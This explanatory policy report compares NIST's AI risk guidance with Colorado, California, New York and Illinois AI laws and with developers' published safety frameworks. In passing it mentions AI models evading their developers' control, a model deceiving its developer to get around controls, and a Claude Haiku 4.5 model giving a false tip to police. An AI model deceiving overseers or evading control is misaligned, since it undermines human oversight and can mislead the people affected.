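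Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a risk program consistent with the AI RMF could help show that a company had met this requirement.

No company was ever able to use that defense. xAI sued over the act and the Justice Department intervened, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, before the original was due to start on 30 June, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the 2024 act will not take effect. Braidwood (2026), in *Colorado’s AI Act was repealed and replaced by SB 26-189*, reports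 that the protection for companies following the AI RMF was also removed.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated technology that materially influences decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. It drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps record-keeping and disclosure duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. From 1 January 2027, a developer must tell its business customers about the system's intended uses, known harmful uses and limitations, and the categories of training data, as far as it knows them. The developer and its business customers must each keep records of their compliance for at least three years.

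These duties would partly solve the insurance company's problem of getting training data details from its chatbot's supplier. A supplier that sold the model for deciding claims would have to describe the categories of training data. However, a supplier that never marketed its general-purpose model for such decisions would probably have no duties to the insurer, and a chatbot that only answers questions can fall outside the law's scope.

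### Does a draft count as a national standard?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, has the full text under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" on how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

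The Office of the Governor of California (2025) summarizes this as explaining how the company "has incorporated" such standards. The statute is looser, because a company only has to describe its approach, which could be to adopt very little. New York's wording is slightly firmer and requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subject.

SB 53 does not define "national standards". AI 800-1 is NIST's most detailed text on misuse, so a developer could reasonably count it as one. But it is a voluntary guideline and still a draft, and formal standards in the United States usually come from private standards bodies. Some of its 20 practices fit the phrase "industry-consensus best practices", though SIIA's objections suggest that industry did not agree on all of them.

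AI 800-1 is probably not a national standard because it is an unfinished draft. The Generative AI Profile is more likely to qualify because NIST published it in final form. The distinction may matter little in practice, since a developer that discusses other standards and never mentions AI 800-1 would be hard to fault under this wording.

NIST's advice can become enforceable under SB 53 when a large developer writes it into its own framework, because breaking that framework carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose the company in the ransomware example writes in its framework that it will describe every test of catastrophic capabilities in enough detail to reproduce it, as Practice 4.1 recommends. If it then publishes or files only vague descriptions, the attorney general could sue, even though NIST's text is still a voluntary draft. The company could avoid this risk by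 writing that it "takes NIST guidance into account", which commits it to almost nothing. The penalty therefore gives companies a reason to avoid specific promises.

### Three laws for the largest developers

New York's and Illinois's laws follow California's closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's first version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Lawmakers then rewrote it to resemble California's law, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois followed in 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

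All three laws cover "frontier" models, which are broadly trained, general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027, framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
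| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
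| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the penalties in the table apply only to large developers.

Illinois's audit is the most significant addition. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of the published documents. The audit report covers whether the developer substantially complied, where it departed from its duties and why, and how well its internal controls work, including whether it has put senior people in charge. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy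 of the report.

The duty to publish makes the Illinois law firmer than the White House Accord. But the Illinois auditor judges whether a company met the law and followed its own framework, so a company whose framework sets a weak threshold could pass every audit with a dangerous model.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The laws cover a much smaller set of harms than AI 800-1. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

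The model in the ransomware example would not meet this definition because it would add an estimated $100 million a year across many attacks, each directed by criminals. The developer could follow AI 800-1 by writing a threat profile, a risk assessment and a basis for release, but the three state laws would not require it to mention ransomware.

The incident rules are also narrow. A critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a realized catastrophic risk. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly not count, so even New York's 72-hour reporting rule would not have required a report.

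The statutes are stricter than NIST AI 800-1 about marginal risk in one respect, because they leave existing models out of the baseline. They exclude information that is already available in substantially similar form only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot discount dangerous instructions on the ground that a competitor's chatbot also provides them.

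### State duties compared with NIST's recommendations

The table compares the three frontier laws with the closest NIST advice. "Silent" means that the laws impose no specific duty on the subject.

| Subject | NIST recommendation | State duty | Law compared with NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | AI 800-1: initial developers of dual-use foundation models, whatever their revenue | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Narrower |
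| Risks | Practice 1.2: threat profiles for misuse | Catastrophic risks, including loss of control | Narrower on misuse, wider on loss of control |
| Limits set in advance | Practice 2.1: criteria for choosing safeguards | Published thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Stricter |
| Capability tests | Practice 4.1: enough detail to reproduce the test | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Narrower |
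| Release | Practice 5.3: the basis for judging that risk was adequately managed | A general description of how the company reviews risks before release | Narrower |
| Public report | Practice 7.1: published regularly | Published by the day of release | Stricter on timing, narrower on content |
| Withheld information | Practices 7.1 and 7.2: the developer decides, with no list of omissions | An explanation of redactions, and the full text kept for five years | Stricter |
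| Incidents | GV-4.3-002 and Practice 7.3: reports with no deadline | Reports within 15 days or 72 hours | Stricter on deadlines, narrower on events |
| Warnings from staff | Practice 6.3: protection for anyone who reports a misuse problem | California and Illinois protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Stricter for fewer people, and silent in New York |
| Outside researchers | Practice 6.4: disclosure policy and safe harbor | None | Silent |
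| Training data | MG-3.2-003 and Practice 7.1: sources and filtering | None | Silent |
| Outside checks | AI 800-1: evaluators can use the developer's records | Annual audit in Illinois, and a description of third parties' role elsewhere | Stricter in Illinois |

All three states require large developers to publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which the second draft of AI 800-1 does not recommend. Each company still chooses its own thresholds, so it can legally set one so high that no model will reach it for years. But a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it difficult to change a threshold quietly.

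The redaction rule would also help readers of a public report tell a secret result from a missing test. Companies must now describe the type of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. The states are more lenient than Practice 7.1 in accepting trade secrets as a reason for redaction. The rule applies only to redactions, so a company could leave an awkward result out of its summary from the start, though it would risk breaking the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

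The state laws require less detail about tests than the guidance does. Under them, a summary could state that a model showed no significant biological uplift without giving the number of participants. The states accept a system card as the transparency report, so a developer that follows Practice 7.1 in its card could meet both the laws and the guidance with one document. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

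### Federal guidance in place of state incident rules

The three laws contain another way for federal guidance to become binding. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. If the developer does not comply with that document, it violates California law, even if the document is voluntary for everyone else.

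New York has a similar rule but requires copies of the federal reports. Illinois sets stricter conditions because a developer that follows the substitute federal document would count as complying with the whole act. In Illinois, that document must also require independent audits equivalent to the state's.

NIST's existing documents are poorly suited for states to designate as equivalent to their own reporting requirements. The Generative AI Profile and AI 800-1 set no reporting deadlines. The October 2026 practices on AI agents come closer, but reporting under them is voluntary, so California could hardly treat them as equivalent to a 15-day reporting requirement. If NIST adds firm deadlines when it updates its incident response guide, states would have a more suitable document to designate.

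### Did the states copy NIST?

Texas and Colorado lawmakers named NIST's work in their statutes, so its influence there is certain. The overlap between NIST's guidance and the laws of California, New York and Illinois is weaker evidence of influence. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators credit a state working group on frontier AI and note that major developers already published frameworks as an industry practice, but they do not mention NIST. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) also traces key elements of the law to the working group's report. New York's legislators likewise note that developers had adopted such frameworks voluntarily, and Capitol News Illinois reports that the Illinois law follows the California and New York laws.

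NIST may still have had some indirect influence, since developers and state advisers could have read its drafts. But the record supports the simpler explanation that lawmakers made leading companies' existing practices mandatory.

### Could federal action end these laws?

Trump's December 2025 order on a federal disclosure standard is a threat to these state laws, but a president generally cannot cancel a state statute by order. A federal law, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling would be a larger threat. The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White say New York's act is in tension with the administration's push for a single federal law. When Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, he complained that Congress had not passed anything similar.

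Colorado replaced its act less than three weeks after the order blocking enforcement, which shows that a lawsuit can affect a law before any court reaches a final decision. xAI's pending challenge could delay the start of the new law past January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

In the signing statement filed with the Texas Legislature's act in June 2025, the governor wrote that if federal law barred states from enforcing AI rules, he would tell agencies to protect the state's federal funding. By its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode the state laws, the promises in developers' published frameworks would become voluntary again.

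## Have developers followed the guidance?

The best public evidence of whether developers followed NIST's guidance is the documents they write about themselves, which state laws also rely on. Several of these documents cover the same subjects as NIST AI 800-1. This overlap is limited evidence that developers followed the guidance, because the U.S. AI Safety Institute drew on earlier documents from the same companies when it wrote NIST AI 800-1.

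### Who influenced whom

AI companies began publishing policies on severe risks in September 2023, ten months before NIST issued the Profile and the first draft of AI 800-1. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

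The U.S. AI Safety Institute cited some of these policies in the notes to its first draft. For the list of threat profiles, it cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and a policy from Magic, a smaller AI company. For the item on monitoring, it cited policies from companies including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection. For the advice to publish test results, it cited OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 and Anthropic's model card addendum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

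A 2026 system card that reports tests for help with biological weapons would match NIST's advice, but the company might just be doing what OpenAI did in 2023. The second draft of NIST AI 800-1 no longer cites the four company policies beside threat profiles. Its appendix on chemical and biological risks does cite Anthropic's updated policy, OpenAI's o1 system card, and a blog post that criticized OpenAI's tests for help with weapons as unclear.

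Better evidence would be a company adopting a practice that NIST recommended without citing any company as an example. Two such practices are comparing past risk predictions with what happened and listing the people who receive fuller information. OpenAI's May 2026 framework includes neither, although the company may keep such records privately.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI write about NIST

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework mentions NIST once, where OpenAI writes that its approach is "informed by" emerging standards, including the AI RMF and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. OpenAI also credits METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, industry best practices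 and frontier safety laws. The framework does not mention the Generative AI Profile or AI 800-1.

By saying "informed by," OpenAI makes no commitment that an outsider could check. The sentence could be true even if the company ignored half of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories. SB 53's penalties encourage this kind of cautious wording.

OpenAI is more specific about security. It says its program aligns with four ISO standards, and that its outside checks include ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which independent accountants examine a company's controls. Customers can ask to see the ISO 27001 certificate. NIST does not certify companies for following the AI RMF, so citing that framework gives customers much less assurance.

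Anthropic published its own framework on 19 December 2025, and was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic does not mention NIST in its announcement. It traces much of the framework to practices it had followed for years, including its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy and its system cards. It also says that other companies had voluntarily adopted similar approaches, which the law now makes mandatory. Anthropic lists certification under ISO 42001 on its page of voluntary commitments.

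Both companies have worked with NIST by letting its AI unit run tests on their models, but neither credits NIST with much influence on its records. A company has little reason to promise to follow AI 800-1 while it is still a draft that NIST could change or abandon.

Laws seem to have had a larger effect than the guidance. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that those laws mirror the companies' own practices and that stricter state bills failed.

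### OpenAI's framework and ten documentation items

The table compares OpenAI's framework with ten documentation items from the second draft of AI 800-1. "Public" means the framework supplies roughly what the item describes. "Partial" means it supplies some of it, or promises it elsewhere. "Absent" means it contains almost nothing about the item.

| Documentation item | What OpenAI's framework contains | Result |
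|---|---|---|
| 1.2 List of threat profiles | Four categories of risk, with tiers of dangerous ability for three of them, but no step-by-step account of an attack | Partial |
| 1.2 How the developer chose the profiles | The experts and sources it consults, but no argument that the list is complete | Partial |
| 1.2 Plan for updating the list | A review of the whole framework at least every 12 months, and publication of important changes with reasons | Public |
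| 4.1 Test tasks, results and sample data | A promise to report results in a model report and system cards | Partial |
| 4.1 Methods in enough detail to reproduce | No commitment on the level of detail | Absent |
| 4.1 How the tests relate to real risk | A general explanation of what tests can and cannot prove | Partial |
| 4.2 Red team's goal, skills, time and access | A mention of expert red-teaming, without these details | Absent |
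| 5.3 Basis for release | A promise to document why the risk is acceptable | Partial |
| 6.2 Incident process and roles | The steps from detection to a review of lessons, with few roles named | Partial |
| 7.3 Incident reporting process, with an example | Reports to "appropriate authorities" when required, with no example | Partial |

The framework fully includes one item, partly includes seven and omits two. Another reader might score the update plan lower, because it covers the four broad categories while NIST's item covers individual threat profiles.

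A framework describes what a company intends to do, so the table understates what OpenAI discloses. Details marked "absent" may appear in a system card or in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI keeps for practices that go beyond the law. NIST also wrote the items partly for internal files and limited audiences, so a company could record its red team's hours for every exercise and still be marked "absent".

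The two absences matter because SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework. If one OpenAI system card listed every prompt and the next gave only a paragraph of results, the second could still satisfy the framework.

OpenAI makes a stronger promise on release decisions. It says it will document why it accepts the risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. NIST's item does not include those conditions. In the ransomware example, the developer would write that its reasons depend on monitoring that stops half of attackers, and that it will reconsider if the share falls. A later reader could then tell when the company should have acted. OpenAI probably added the conditions for the European code, which its framework is meant to satisfy, though listing them is also sensible for other reasons.

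### A fixed baseline

OpenAI's second tier for chemical and biological weapons measures marginal risk against a different baseline from NIST's. The tier covers a model that gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than unlimited access to the tools "available in 2021" would. NIST's baseline also includes the models already on the market.

Suppose 10% of novices could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 25% could do it with chatbots already on the market, and 30% could do it with a new model. The new model adds five percentage points under NIST's approach and 20 under OpenAI's. If the next model raised the share to 35%, it would again add five points under NIST's approach, but 25 under OpenAI's. A fixed baseline therefore shows when small increases have added up to a large one.

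Comparing new models with 2021 also has a drawback, because over time nearly all of them will look dangerous, including those that add nothing to what criminals can already get. The tier would then be a poor guide to which release deserves the most attention. A developer could report both the total change since 2021 and the latest model's share of it.

OpenAI's cyber tiers also show why a tier cannot replace a threat profile. The model in the ransomware example might belong in Tier 1, which covers material technical help with known methods of attack, or in Tier 2, whose examples include the ability to "automate and scale the volume of existing cyberattacks". The tier descriptions contain no estimate of how many more attacks would follow, so staff could reasonably disagree about which tier applies. Under AI 800-1, they could base that discussion on the 25% calculation.

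### Google, Meta, xAI and others

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, regularly grades developers. It has its own views on how strict companies should be, but its notes on each company are useful even without the grades.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) describes two main risks in its xAI entry, malicious use and loss of control. xAI had not set out a formal process for identifying risks, but it had set thresholds for catastrophic misuse in expected deaths and economic damage. This is close to what NIST's first draft recommended and its second draft dropped, but xAI left out the explanation of coverage that both drafts include. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy specified no measures for finding new kinds of risk before release, though its red-teaming and bug bounties could help. The reviewers found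 no public safety framework for three of the companies they examined.

A framework is more convincing when a company can show that it changed what the company did. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) gives one example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model did not reach any of the listed thresholds for dangerous abilities, but it did reach an earlier alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. This roughly fits the advice in Practice 2.2 of AI 800-1 to have concrete steps to take if measurements come out worse than planned. Meta, however, had not updated the system card for Llama 4 Maverick to reflect later changes.

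By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute thought developers' frameworks were more complete but had "weak teeth". Some still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The second draft of AI 800-1 recommends none of these, so a company could follow it and still receive the same criticism.

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. Unlike AI 800-1, these standards have gone through a consensus process and formal approval. A framework could compare well with them even if its developer had not used NIST's guidance.

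### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest measurement of what developers disclose is an annual index from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and researchers at other universities. The researchers give a developer one point for each of 100 indicators its disclosures satisfy. The indicators cover how the company built its model, the model itself, and what happens after release.

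*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) reported an average score of 40 across 13 companies. The average in May 2024, two months before NIST published its two documents, was 58. IBM scored highest in 2025, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finished the scores, and did not work on the project afterwards.

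The drop does not prove that companies became more secretive after NIST's advice, because the index also changed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) added new indicators and made several others stricter. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time.

The newcomers can hardly explain the whole fall. If the other nine companies had averaged 58 again and all four newcomers had scored zero, the overall average would still have been 40:

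(9 × 58 + 4 × 0) / 13 ≈ 40

The 2024 average covered a slightly different group of companies, so the comparison is only rough. But unless the newcomers disclosed almost nothing, the returning companies must have lost points too. Stricter indicators caused some of that loss. Nothing in the scores suggests that NIST's advice made developers more open in general.

The scores also depend on how the researchers collect information. For 2025, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta, submitted reports on their own models, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic. A company that writes its own report can include unpublished facts, so a gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores could partly reflect who wrote the reports.

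In the 2024 round, developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This suggests that asking companies directly and then publishing their scores can get them to disclose more. NIST recommends publishing reports, but it does not ask companies why a report is missing or compare one company's report with another's.

The index is also only a loose measure of whether companies follow NIST. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic's web crawler follows website owners' instructions and skips password-protected pages. That is useful to publishers who want to keep articles out of training data, but a reader worried about biological weapons would rather know whether Anthropic filtered out dangerous research, which is the kind of detail Practice 7.1 recommends sharing. The 2025 scores also cover older models (Claude 4, OpenAI's o3, Gemini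 2.5 and Llama 4).

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, studied what 13 providers publish after release, including whether they share usage information and report incidents and policy violations. Its researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). An agreed format for such reports would have made the work much easier, but neither NIST document supplies one.

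### The Berkeley profile

The Generative AI Profile has had a clearer effect on other people's guidance than on developers' public documents. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted the AI RMF for companies that build large general-purpose models in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. Version 1.1, dated January 2025, added actions and resources from NIST AI 600-1. Jessica Newman had criticized NIST for leaving out harm to workers, and the new version has more on disruption to the labor market.

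The Berkeley profile has the same basic structure as NIST's, but it tells readers where to start. It lists nine high-priority steps and treats them as the minimum for anyone using the profile. Developers should, for example:

- set risk-tolerance thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks
- track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet
- check all the high-priority steps before each major decision to develop or release a model
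- report risk factors to outsiders through system cards, model cards or similar documents

NIST's Profile has actions on most of these subjects, but they are scattered among 212 with no minimum set.

The Berkeley team recommends recording the safeguards a company considered and the reasons for its choices, and publishing much of this documentation. A company can responsibly leave details such as security weaknesses out of the public version, especially if auditors can see them. In the ransomware example, a reader would learn whether managers had considered limiting the model to verified customers from the start and, if so, why they decided against it.

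The profile also helps in the case of the insurance company that could not get training data details from its supplier. Barrett and colleagues assign each task to the organization that has the information or ability to do it, or has substantially more of either than others in the supply chain. The supplier should therefore assess the risks in its own training data, and the insurer would be responsible for the old customer letters it added.

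The Berkeley profile is also voluntary, and a company that follows it does not have to say so. The team tested its draft guidance on real foundation models and published the trial separately as a "retrospective test". Such a test can show whether the guidance makes sense for real products and where outsiders lack information. Because the models already exist, it cannot show whether following the guidance from the start would have changed the developer's decisions. Finding that out would require a developer to use the profile while building a model and then let an outsider read the resulting documentation.
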